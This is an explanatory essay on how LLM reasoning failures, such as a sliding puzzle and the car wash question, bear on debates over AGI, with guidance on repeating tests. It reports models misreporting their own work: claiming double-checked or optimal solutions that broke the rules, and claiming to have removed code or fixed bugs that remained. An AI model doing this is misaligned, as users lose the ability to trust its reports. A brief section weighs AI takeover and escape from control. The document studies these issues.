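# What a few AI failures can tell us about AGI, and which failures count as evidence

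## The question, and the 2025 essay that posed it

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to be useful. LLMs can do many things that most people can't, but they also make some mistakes that a schoolchild wouldn't. Sceptics cite these mistakes as evidence that LLMs won't lead, at least on their own, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Optimists answer that the next model will get the question right, as it often does.

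Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 15 April 2025, makes the sceptical argument more carefully than most. The essay opens with three beliefs. Sotala thinks the failures he collected are strong evidence that LLMs, and more generally systems built on the transformer (the network design behind them), won't reach AGI without some new breakthrough. He also thinks the big AI labs might fix those failures as soon as they read about them. And if a later model then passes every test in the essay, he won't count that as evidence that it can reach AGI.

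Can a person consistently hold all three? Sotala himself calls this a "weird epistemic position". He seems to want the tests to count as evidence when models fail but not when they pass, as someone who had already made up his mind would.

Sotala's reason depends on the failures being surprising. He is certain that a little training on any of the tasks would fix the failure, but it bothers him that the models needed such training at all. They had already learned from an enormous range of material, and a child in elementary school could do many of the tasks. If all that learning did not carry over to something so simple, he argues, it probably won't carry over to the really new problems that an AGI would have to handle. If so, a lab that trains its model on one of his tests improves the test result without fixing the cause of the failure.

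The wording of Sotala's main claim varies a little. In the audio edition of his essay, the claim is that current approaches "won't get us AGI", while the written text now adds a qualification about breakthroughs. In a reply to a reader, Sotala explained that he doesn't consider transformers incapable of AGI, but expects that getting there would take at least a few more breakthroughs.

The models he tested date from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what models can do in December 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, it is the latest of hundreds of long-standing open problems that people have solved with AI since September.

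That has not settled the argument. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like maths and coding. A model could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Researchers also still draw Sotala's inference. Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind* quotes Song, who co-wrote a 2026 survey of reasoning failures in LLMs. Song thinks that scaling alone is unlikely to fix all of these failures and that human-level reasoning may need changes to the architecture.

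Some of the disagreement comes from the word AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as a system that matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its abilities, which they measure with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition isn't general, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Sotala's view is closer to the second. He thinks a general intelligence has to recognise when a situation is new and change its behaviour accordingly, so he gives more weight to small failures on unfamiliar tasks than to high scores on familiar ones.

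### The sliding puzzle

The first test in the essay is a puzzle on a three-by-three grid, with six named pieces and three empty squares. A piece may move up, down, left or right into an empty square next to it. Sotala asked several models for the smallest number of moves that leads from the first arrangement to the second:

```
Start                        Target

Sun     Leaf     .           Snake   Star    Flower
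Bell    Snake    Star        .       Sun     .
.       Flower   .           Leaf    .       Bell
```

The answer is 15, and proving it takes no search at all. For each piece, count how many squares it has to travel, ignoring whatever stands in its way:

| Piece | Route to its target | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1 down, 1 right | 2 |
| Leaf | 2 down, 1 left | 3 |
| Bell | 1 down, 2 right | 3 |
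| Snake | 1 up, 1 left | 2 |
| Star | 1 up, 1 left | 2 |
| Flower | 2 up, 1 right | 3 |
| Total | | 15 |

Each move shifts one piece by one square, so it can lower the total by at most one, and any solution needs at least 15 moves. The following solution takes exactly 15. Bell moves down, Snake moves left, Flower moves right, Star moves up into the corner, and Flower moves up. Bell then moves right twice, Leaf moves down twice and then left, and Sun moves right and then down into the centre. Finally, Star moves left, Flower moves up, and Snake moves up. A reader of the essay found this solution by hand, working only in text to put himself in roughly the position of an LLM. He made several mistakes along the way and was 80% confident in the result.

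The same count rules out one of the wrong answers. Every legal move changes the total by exactly one, up or down, and the total has to go from 15 to 0, so every solution has an odd number of moves. GPT-4.5 moved pieces until they matched the target and then claimed a minimum of 30 moves, which it described as "carefully reasoned and optimized". Since 30 is even, the model must have either miscounted or broken the rules. Sotala reports that it broke them, as did DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Grok 3, by moving a piece diagonally at some point. All four admitted the move was illegal once he pointed it out. Grok 3 analysed its mistake but never looked for another solution.

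The result was stranger with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Sotala ran with extended thinking switched on. This setting makes it a reasoning model, an LLM trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In those steps Claude repeatedly stated that it had double-checked the solution, but its seventh move sent Snake both left, into a square that Flower occupied, and to "position 6", where Snake already was. Snake was missing from the next diagram. Then Snake came back but Star was missing, and when Star returned, Snake disappeared again. When asked about move 7, Claude reworded the description but kept the illegal move.

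Sotala then tried asking about the method first. He described the puzzle without giving the arrangement of the pieces, and asked how to find the shortest solution. (His prompt said "9x9", presumably meaning nine squares.) Claude named a suitable algorithm. When he gave it the arrangement in the next message, it wrote a program, ran it, and found the 15-move solution. So Claude 3.7 had the means to solve the puzzle but hadn't used them when Sotala asked for the answer directly. He says this is common with LLMs, which can describe the best way to solve a problem when asked but fail to apply it without that nudge.

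### The other tests

Most of the remaining tests come from ordinary use. Sotala wrote instructions for a coaching assistant that included "Ask exactly one question at a time" and a limit of one paragraph per reply. He entered them through Anthropic's developer tools so that Claude's default instructions would not interfere. Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7 kept asking several questions over several paragraphs, as had every GPT model he had tried for coaching, up to GPT-4o. A more insistent version, with an instruction to stop writing as soon as the answer contained a question mark, did not work consistently either. GPT-4.5 seemed to comply, but he had tried it only once, briefly.

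A human player repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe in a single chat by using the same strategy, a fork, which creates two threats when the opponent can block only one. The player kept urging o1 to try something different. It did, apparently at random, and sometimes it played a mirror image of a game it had already lost. In the last game, o1 finally defended properly. The player ignored o1's own threat and set up one more fork to see what would happen, and o1 conceded even though it had a winning move.

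Another pattern appears in programming, where a model reports that it has found a bug but returns code that still contains it. Sotala saw Claude Sonnet 3.6 do this with simple Python scripts it had written itself, none longer than a few hundred lines. He gave up on the model and found the bug himself in ten minutes. He also cites the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who asked o1 to remove an outdated function. Twice o1 said it had removed the function but returned code that still used it. When Goertzel pressed further, it replaced the function with one that doesn't exist.

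Sotala finds the slips in fiction most telling. He discussed with Claude how a child of two or three would think, then asked it to write one. When he showed the scenes to Claude in a fresh chat, it judged the child to be between four and seven. In a story set on a planet where most people are hundreds of years old, Claude kept writing a teenager or young adult as if they had decades of experience. In one scene, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in the pocket, and later touched the object in her pocket. Claude also suggested that two federal agents sent to investigate a haunted hospital pose as health inspectors, although they had the legal authority to walk in.

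These cases vary in quality as evidence. Anyone can check the sliding puzzle or the outdated function. Judging the fiction depends more on taste, and a reader objected that American law enforcement officers do sometimes pose as members of another agency, so the health inspectors may not be much of an error. Sotala also ran into the coaching and fiction examples while doing something else, so he remembers the failures but has no count of the successes to compare them with.

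### Templates

Sotala suspects these failures have more than one cause. A model may apply a stock pattern where it makes no sense, fail to identify which pattern to apply, or have none that fits. He lists weak spatial reasoning separately. His essay relies most on an idea from Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong writer, who calls these stored patterns templates.

According to Ruthenis, an LLM responds to a problem by retrieving the most similar one it has stored, filling in some details, and solving that one instead. A person may also start from a stored pattern, but then looks at the actual problem and reworks the pattern until it fits. Ruthenis compares this to filling in an irregular shape on paper, either by colouring it with a pencil or by covering it with ready-made cutouts. The pencil can fill any shape from the start. Enough cutouts can match the outline as closely as you like, but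 a complicated shape requires a vast collection. In this analogy, LLMs use cutouts, and better models have more of them.

Sotala reads his own examples this way. Coaching conversations usually contain several questions at once, so the model asks several, regardless of its instructions. Characters in stories usually reflect on their feelings, so the toddler does too. He admits to the same kind of lapse. During a power cut, he once decided he might as well play a video game, though people tend to notice such mistakes a moment later. He thinks that current LLMs lack some quality of actually looking at the problem, and that more training on particular tasks hides this without fixing it.

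Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), which Sotala calls the most plausible near-term forecast, goes further. A person who can do one task can usually do a very similar one. Ruthenis thinks LLMs' skill is limited to problems whose solutions appear in the training data and problems very similar to them. He thinks LLMs seem to generalise beyond these mostly because we have a poor idea of what the data contain.

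This account only partly fits the sliding puzzle. Shuffling pieces until they match and then calling the result optimal does look like going through the motions of a solution. But pieces that vanish from the board look more like a failure to keep track of where things are, and it isn't obvious that templates have anything to do with that. The account can also be made to fit either outcome, by saying that a model had a close enough template when it succeeds and lacked one when it fails. Without an independent way to tell which templates a model has, it is hard to say what result would count against the account.

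Mathematics is the closest thing to a test of these predictions. In March 2025, Ruthenis expected that longer chains of reasoning would not lead to AI solving maths, and said that if they did, it might invalidate the rest of his predictions. Sotala expected LLMs to keep getting impressive scores in maths and programming "while failing to produce much in the way of novel results" or generalising outside those fields. The part about novel results has failed if mathematical ones count, though maths isn't solved in the sense of having nothing left to prove. The part about other fields is still in dispute.

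### Putting evidence into odds

"Strong evidence" and "zero evidence" are claims about quantity, and Bayes' rule gives a simple way to write them down. In the odds form, which University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* sets out, it reads:

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The odds are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its rival. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false.

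Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives the example of a medical test. There are four healthy patients for every sick one, so the odds that a given patient is sick are 1:4, a probability of 20%. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3, and raises the odds to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. The patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick because the test also comes back positive for so many healthy people. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 10/70, or 1/7, and lowers the odds to 1:28, a probability of a little over 3%.

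For the sliding puzzle, the claim is that LLMs need new breakthroughs to reach AGI, and the evidence is that Claude 3.7 lost track of the pieces. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely such a failure is if the claim is true, compared with how likely it would be if LLMs were on course for AGI but not there yet. When Sotala calls the failures surprising, he is in effect saying that the second probability is low.

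His refusal to learn anything from a later success means he assigns a pass a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. That makes sense if the lab has since trained its model on the puzzle, because a model that can't handle new problems would then pass about as often as one that can. It is much harder to defend if the model passes without such training.

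## Decide which claim about AGI the failure is meant to test

Claude 3.7 lost track of the pieces in Sotala's sliding puzzle, a failure by one model on one task. People cite failures like this as evidence against at least five claims about AGI, and a failure that refutes one claim may be only weak evidence against another.

| Claim | What one real failure could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
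| This model has this skill | That the model doesn't use the skill reliably, at least when asked in this way | That the model can't do the task under any conditions |
| This model reasons generally | That its reasoning has a gap | How wide the gap is |
| AGI is already here | That it isn't, if the definition rules out this failure | Much at all, if the definition allows for odd failures |
| The current approach can reach AGI without new breakthroughs | That the approach hasn't got there yet, and perhaps what is missing | That it never will |
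| AGI will come by a given date | That some work remains | How long the work will take |

A person can consistently accept some of these claims and reject others. Sotala thinks most forecasts of very capable AI within five years assume that no breakthrough is needed, so the failures he describes count against those forecasts too. But he grants that a breakthrough could come at any time, so AGI might arrive early even if he is right about the current approach.

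Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, combines them differently. His forecast is for what he calls minimal AGI, which The Decoder describes as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In September 2026 he said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived, but still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Someone with Legg's views can accept that today's models fail at easy tasks without changing the forecast much.

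### Refuting a claim or shifting its odds

"This model can do everything people can" is a universal claim, so a single task that people can do and the model can't makes it false. That one failure doesn't refute the weaker claim that "this model can do almost everything people can", and ten more probably wouldn't either.

A claim about what an approach can become is harder to refute. The claim that the current approach can reach AGI, for example, means that some future system of this kind would qualify. Present systems would fail at some things even if that were true, so their failures can change how likely the claim is but can't disprove it.

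Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a failure like the sliding puzzle has a 90% chance of appearing if LLMs need new breakthroughs, and a 60% chance if they only need further development. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so someone who started at a 50% probability that breakthroughs are needed would move to 60% after seeing the failure. By contrast, the claim that the model can already do everything people can rules out any real failure, so one is enough to disprove it.

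Arguments can also change how likely a claim seems. Sotala was at first about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change his overall picture. Then a reader suggested that long training on reasoning gives a model feedback that ordinary training lacks. Sotala reasoned that a model could learn to check repeatedly whether anything it had written was unrealistic or contradicted an earlier detail, which might fix the failures in his own examples. His confidence fell to 30% at most, without any new test result.

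The claim also depends on what "the current approach" includes. Another reader agreed that a bare transformer probably won't reach AGI, but expected agents built on transformers to get there once developers add better memory, which the reader thought would take only integration and improvement. Sotala replied that one breakthrough might be enough to fix the failures in his essay, and that it might be memory. Part of their disagreement is over whether better memory would count as a breakthrough, and testing models on more puzzles won't settle that.

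### The dispute in Nature

In February 2026, Nature published an essay by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, who argue that current LLMs already have general intelligence. They start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), and add that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

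Chen and colleagues compare LLMs with individual people, who are competent in many fields and good at some, but have gaps and make mistakes. As Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, explains their argument, no individual would qualify if "a human" meant a composite of all the experts.

Erika Johnson, writing about the essay for the university, describes its three levels of evidence. The lowest is the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. The second is expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues thought LLMs had reached the first two levels, and they don't require the third for general intelligence.

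Under this definition, an odd failure hardly counts as evidence against AGI. LLMs sometimes confidently state invented facts, but people also have false memories, and the essay treats both as compatible with general intelligence.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised LLMs, published a short reply in Nature, with a longer version in Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They take AGI to mean robust, flexible competence across a wide range of tasks and environments, including new ones. They argue that high scores on benchmarks (standard tests) don't establish such competence, partly because developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on very similar material.

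They also argue that the right output can come from the wrong process. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason flexibly. In a more recent comparison, LLMs often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges did. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people often withheld judgment, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

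An odd failure matters much more under this definition. A model that wins olympiad medals but breaks down when someone slightly changes a familiar task lacks the robustness that Marcus and his co-authors mean by AGI. They also list solutions to open problems in mathematics among the results that don't establish general intelligence, so November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably wouldn't change their minds.

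The two sides could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AGI is here. Neither definition is quite satisfactory.

It is hard to see what would count against the first claim. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but accuse critics of anthropocentric bias for objecting that LLMs have no body. They point out that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Story answers that the alien might well be intelligent but wouldn't have AGI as they define it, because it couldn't do some of the things humans do. A defender could likewise dismiss any other failure by calling the task inessential or placing it among the few that "almost all" leaves out. Until someone says which failures, or how many, would refute the claim, the sliding puzzle can't count against it.

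Marcus and his co-authors don't say how much robustness is enough, either. Some of their supporting evidence is also weak. They cite 2023 studies of how much of people's work AI could do, which predate today's systems, and a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That forecast depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

Their complaint that others have redefined AGI is only partly fair. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs were general even though they were barely articulate.

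### How much room a definition leaves for failure

Under some definitions, one failure is enough to show that a system isn't AGI, provided that the failure is on something people can typically do. The ARC Prize is an organisation that makes puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. By its definition, as reported in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, there is no AGI as long as people can still find problems that humans can do and AI can't. Legg's test for minimal AGI is nearly as strict. A system has to pass all the typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it have to search for weak points for months without finding any.

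Marcus has also backed a more lenient test. He and Miles Brundage proposed ten hard tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality, so a system could fail two and still pass. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, expects an AGI that is "still going to be jagged", meaning much better at some things than others, but with a high minimum level on almost any intellectual task at a computer. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has used a definition that an AI could meet by creating a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. An AI that fails a sliding puzzle could still meet that definition.

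When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Huang said that AGI had arrived, and Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, so a sceptic who cites a failure in reply has to guess what they were claiming.

Even a numerical definition of AGI requires a choice about how much a weakness should count. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote, gives ten abilities equal weight and adds up the points. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for storing long-term memories. Only 100% counts as AGI, so that zero would rule out AGI even if the other nine scores were perfect. A mistake on one puzzle, though, would barely change the total.

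Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up points lets a system make up for having no memory by being good at mathematics. He took an earlier version of the same ten scores and combined them in several ways:

| Method | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 58% |
| Fourati's measure, which averages over stricter and more lenient methods | 24% |
| Geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root | 16% |
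| Harmonic mean, which the weakest scores dominate | 0% |

The 16% is less reliable than it looks. GPT-5's memory score of zero would have made the whole result zero, so Fourati replaced it with one in a million. If he had chosen one in a thousand, the result would have roughly doubled without any change in GPT-5's abilities.

### The objection that people fail too

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against reading much into odd failures. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. In their view, any such system will have blind spots, and an AI's will look strange to us because it works so differently from us. People fall for optical illusions, but nobody takes this as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

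They conclude that a bizarre failure on one task isn't evidence against a system's general intelligence, and that a high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't establish broad abilities. They are right that one failure proves little. But it can still be weak evidence, and a failure on something many other tasks depend on, such as keeping track of where things are, may be stronger evidence.

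Readers of Sotala's essay raised the objection too. One said that students who have learned to solve a puzzle often don't apply the lesson when an experimenter changes its names and appearance. Another thought that most people would struggle with the sliding puzzle, since it takes some mathematics to know that a solution is the shortest. Sotala agreed about the mathematics, but replied that nobody needs it to see that a move is illegal once someone points to it. So Claude's failure to drop the illegal move after Sotala asked about it is a better comparison with people than its failure to find the 15-move solution, which is a much more ordinary mistake.

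So the objection works against the argument that a model can't be generally intelligent because it makes silly mistakes, since that argument would also rule out people. But if AGI is defined by comparison with people, the objection doesn't answer evidence that most people can do a task the model can't. Getting that evidence requires knowing how well people do the task.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41% of them, while the human average was 64%, with a standard deviation of about 23 points. The model was therefore about one standard deviation below average, which would put it ahead of roughly one person in six if human scores follow a bell curve. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 75%, above the human average.

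Some critics reject the comparison itself. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the comments at Daily Nous, argues that a big enough look-up table could produce all the right answers without being intelligent, and that we credit other people with intelligence partly because we know they are doing something similar to what we do. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a separate letter to Nature, adds that we know LLMs work by predicting the next piece of text. He thinks this explains their behaviour without assuming they are intelligent.

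That argument seems too quick. Knowing what developers trained a model to do doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem, and Bergen, who co-wrote the original essay with three others, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. The argument would also make failures much weaker evidence, because if perfect answers couldn't show that a system is intelligent, a wrong answer would matter mainly as a clue to how the system works.

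### "Never X" and "always some X"

A reader warned Sotala that people who name something LLMs can't do and conclude that LLMs can't reach AGI have often been wrong within months, and gave Marcus as the main example. Sotala answered that he was making a different claim. He expected that developers could train LLMs to solve the sliding puzzle, and that the LLMs would then "continue to show puzzling deficiencies in other important tasks" for which they had no explicit training.

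The two predictions differ in the order of their parts:

- **Never X:** there is a task that every future LLM will fail.
- **Always some X:** for every future LLM, there is a task that it will fail.

The first prediction is much riskier because it is about one task, and a single model that can do that task would prove it wrong. The second allows the task to change with each new model, so a model could solve the sliding puzzle and everything else in the essay without refuting it. Refuting it would require a model for which people search hard and find no such task, which is close to what Legg's test requires.

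The second prediction is also easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. Humans will always have some blind spot too, so "always some X" counts against AGI only if the failures are on tasks that matter and that people handle without special training. The claim therefore depends mostly on what "important" and "explicitly trained" mean, and Sotala would have to define both terms before anyone could test it.

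### Capable without being general

Another reader accepted that the failures Sotala described might rule out AGI, "because of the 'General'", but thought they implied much less about danger. An AI could make basic mistakes in areas missing from its training and still be superhuman at persuasion or strategy. It might even be good at finding its own weak areas and building the training material to fix them.

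Sotala agreed that an AI could become superhuman at persuasion, hacking or designing bioweapons without being general, but he doubted that this would be enough for it to take over the world. An AI that killed everyone with a bioweapon would have nobody left to maintain the infrastructure it runs on, unless automation had also advanced a great deal. One that used hacking to extort people would soon be in a conflict unlike any before, and it would lack the ability to handle new situations. But he thought that such an AI might still destroy humanity in the process of failing.

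Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also think that very uneven systems could transform society long before AGI. They say a system with large gaps may need people to fill them, which could make it less likely to escape human control. But it may also be superhuman at one thing while lacking the common sense to do it safely. They add that some minimum level of memory or planning is probably necessary before a special talent has much effect, so a basic failure can still be relevant to risk. Someone who wants to know whether a model is dangerous at hacking, though, should test it at hacking, regardless of how well it solves a sliding puzzle.

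### A form to fill in

Before arguing from a failure, it helps to write down the claim, the definition of AGI, the system and the date. People often leave out the system, though the result can depend on it. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and works out the goals for itself. It scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software around a model in a test) that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The solution OpenAI announced to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model. Astra helped check the proof, which isn't evidence that Astra could have found it.

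| To fill in | What to write | Sotala's sliding puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact claim that the failure is supposed to count against | The current approach can reach AGI without new breakthroughs |
| Definition of AGI | What the system must be able to do, and which failures the definition allows | It recognises when a situation is new and adapts; allowed failures not stated |
| System | The model, its settings and its tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking on, answering without running code |
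| Date | When the test took place, and any deadline in the claim | April 2025 or earlier; no deadline |

If the claim in the first row were "AGI is already here", the third row would have to change too, because a failure by Claude 3.7 in 2025 is no evidence that GPT-6 Astra would fail the same way.

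## Check that the failure repeats

One wrong answer may be a slip that a model makes once in forty attempts, or it may be what the model always does. Someone who wants to use it as evidence can find out which in four steps:

1. Write down the exact model version, the settings and the whole prompt, including any instructions that the product adds.
2. Ask the same question many times, starting a new chat each time.
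3. Reword the question, and try a version in which the right answer changes.
4. Put the question to people under the same conditions.

Between them, several testers have done all of this for one question, which spread on social media in February 2026.

### The car wash question

A Mastodon user called Kévin asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

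The largest test is *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, which Wunderlich wrote for Opper, a company that offers access to many models through one service. The post recommends Opper's own tools for making models more reliable, so the company has something to gain from bad results. But the method is simple, and Opper has published the data from every run.

Wunderlich first sent the question to 53 models once each, with the providers' default settings and no system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts). Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. Eleven chose to drive and 42 to walk. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times:

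| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 |
| 1 or 2 | 7 |
| 0 | 33 |

The share of right answers hardly changed when the 53 models were each asked ten times instead of once, going from 11 of 53 (21%) to 106 of 530 (20%). Wunderlich writes that the results got worse, since only five models were right every time, but that number fell mostly because a model is less likely to be right ten times than once.

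The models that looked good did change, though. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the single call and then wrong all ten times, while GLM-4.7 was wrong on the single call and then right six times. One call per model therefore gave a good estimate of the average across all models, but a poor estimate for some individual models.

Sonar's one successful answer was based on the claim that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. This reasoning had nothing to do with where the car was. Sonar's answers in the ten later runs used the same argument but recommended walking.

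### How much a few runs can show

A 95% confidence interval gives, roughly, the range of true failure rates that fit a result. Suppose a model fails ten times in ten runs. If its true failure rate were 69%, that would happen with probability 0.69^10, or about 2.5%, and at lower rates it would be less likely still. The interval therefore runs from 69% to 100%. The same method gives these ranges:

| Result | True failure rates that fit |
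|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1 run | 2.5% to 100% |
| 10 failures in 10 runs | 69% to 100% |
| 3 failures in 10 runs | 7% to 65% |
| No failures in 10 runs | 0% to 31% |
| No failures in 20 runs | 0% to 17% |
| No failures in 100 runs | 0% to 4% |

A screenshot of one wrong answer shows that the model can fail, but gives almost no information about how often. The same goes for a single success. Sotala tried his coaching instructions on GPT-4.5 only once, so its apparent success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

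Thirty-three models failed all ten runs, which is good evidence that each of them usually gets this question wrong under these conditions. Five models got all ten right, which is equally strong evidence but still allows a failure rate of up to 31%. With so many models tested, some of the perfect scores could also be luck, since a model that is right 80% of the time gets ten in a row about one time in nine. Wunderlich's data can't reliably distinguish the five models that scored ten from the two that scored eight.

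These ranges assume that the runs are independent. The tic-tac-toe games that o1 kept losing in Sotala's essay weren't independent, because they all took place in one chat, where o1 could see its earlier losses. They show that it failed to recover within that conversation. Estimating how often it falls for a fork would have required a new chat for each game.

With the method above, it takes about 370,000 runs without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 attempts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating on the problems a model is most likely to fail.

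It also helps to check how many runs a tester did. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) describes asking eight models 100 easy questions ten times each, but gives the total as 300 responses per model, which is three per question. The scores also fit three runs. Each category has five questions, so ten runs would give 50 answers per category, and scores would differ by multiples of 2 points. The paper reports differences such as 26.7 points, which is 4 of the 15 answers that three runs would give.

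The number of runs affects the paper's main comparison, between how often a model is right and how many questions it gets right every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly 74% of the time but got only 58% of the questions right every time. If "every time" means three runs, ten would probably have widened that gap.

### Settings and surrounding instructions

Jo's experiment shows how much the rest of the prompt can matter. It used one dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a distance of 100 metres, and a temperature of 0.7 (the temperature controls how much a model's answers vary from run to run). Jo put the question 20 times under each of six conditions:

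| What the model received besides the question | Right answers in 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role, and facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| The role, and an instruction to work through the situation, task, action and result | 17 |
| The role, the facts and the instruction | 19 |
| All of these, and some further background | 20 |

"Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets the car wash question wrong" is therefore a fair summary of the first row but a misleading one of the last. The difference between 6 and 17 is too large to attribute to chance. Jo also credits the facts with a further 10 percentage points and the background with 5, but those gains are only two answers and one answer, so they could be due to chance.

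Jo had to fix the scoring before getting these results. The first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed any response that discussed both as ambiguous, so every condition scored 0%. Anyone who automates a test like this should also read some of the answers.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the role and the four-part instruction, it was right in all 100 runs. When Jo put the same instruction inside an interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long, the model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. So a user of that product and a researcher with the short prompt could both test Sonnet 4.6, report their results honestly, and disagree about whether it fails.

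Setting the temperature for Sonnet 4.6 also switched off its extended thinking, so all these results of Jo's are for the model without it. Thinking made a big difference to this question elsewhere. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, says in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the failures typically come from smaller models or from ones with thinking switched off. *The Carwash Test, Part II* reports a retest in which every GPT model failed with thinking off and all but GPT 5.4 passed with it on.

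In the same retest, ChatGPT gave the same wrong answer, word for word, under four different model names. The retest concluded that all four names led to one way of producing the response. If so, four screenshots that seem to show four models failing are closer to evidence of one failure.

On Tang's wider set of questions, thinking added only about 3 percentage points to the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and scores in some categories fell. Tang suggests that the models sometimes talk themselves out of a good first answer. The largest fall was 26.7 points, in GPT-5.4's score on naive physics. That is probably 4 answers out of 15, on only five questions, so it's weak evidence for any theory about overthinking.

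### Is the question ambiguous?

Some people blamed the question because it doesn't say where the car is. If the car is already at the car wash, walking is the right answer. Claude Opus 4.5 told Wunderlich to walk there and then drive the car through the wash. That makes sense on this reading, though Wunderlich treats it as absurd.

*The Car Wash Test* argues that the question isn't really ambiguous, because people in conversation assume the ordinary situation unless told otherwise. Here that means the user is with the car and the car works. The wording also supports this, since someone whose only car is already at the car wash could hardly drive there.

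A tester can also check whether ambiguity caused a failure by adding the missing fact. Jo's third condition included the facts that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway. Sonnet 4.5 still gave the wrong answer in 14 of 20 runs. Its score rose from zero, so ambiguity may explain some of this model's failures, but it can't explain most of them.

### Rewording it so that the answer changes

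Even a right answer can mislead. A model may answer "drive" because it has recognized that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to answer "drive" whenever someone offers a choice between walking and driving. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a second question can distinguish these two cases. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, a model that understood the first question should answer "walk".

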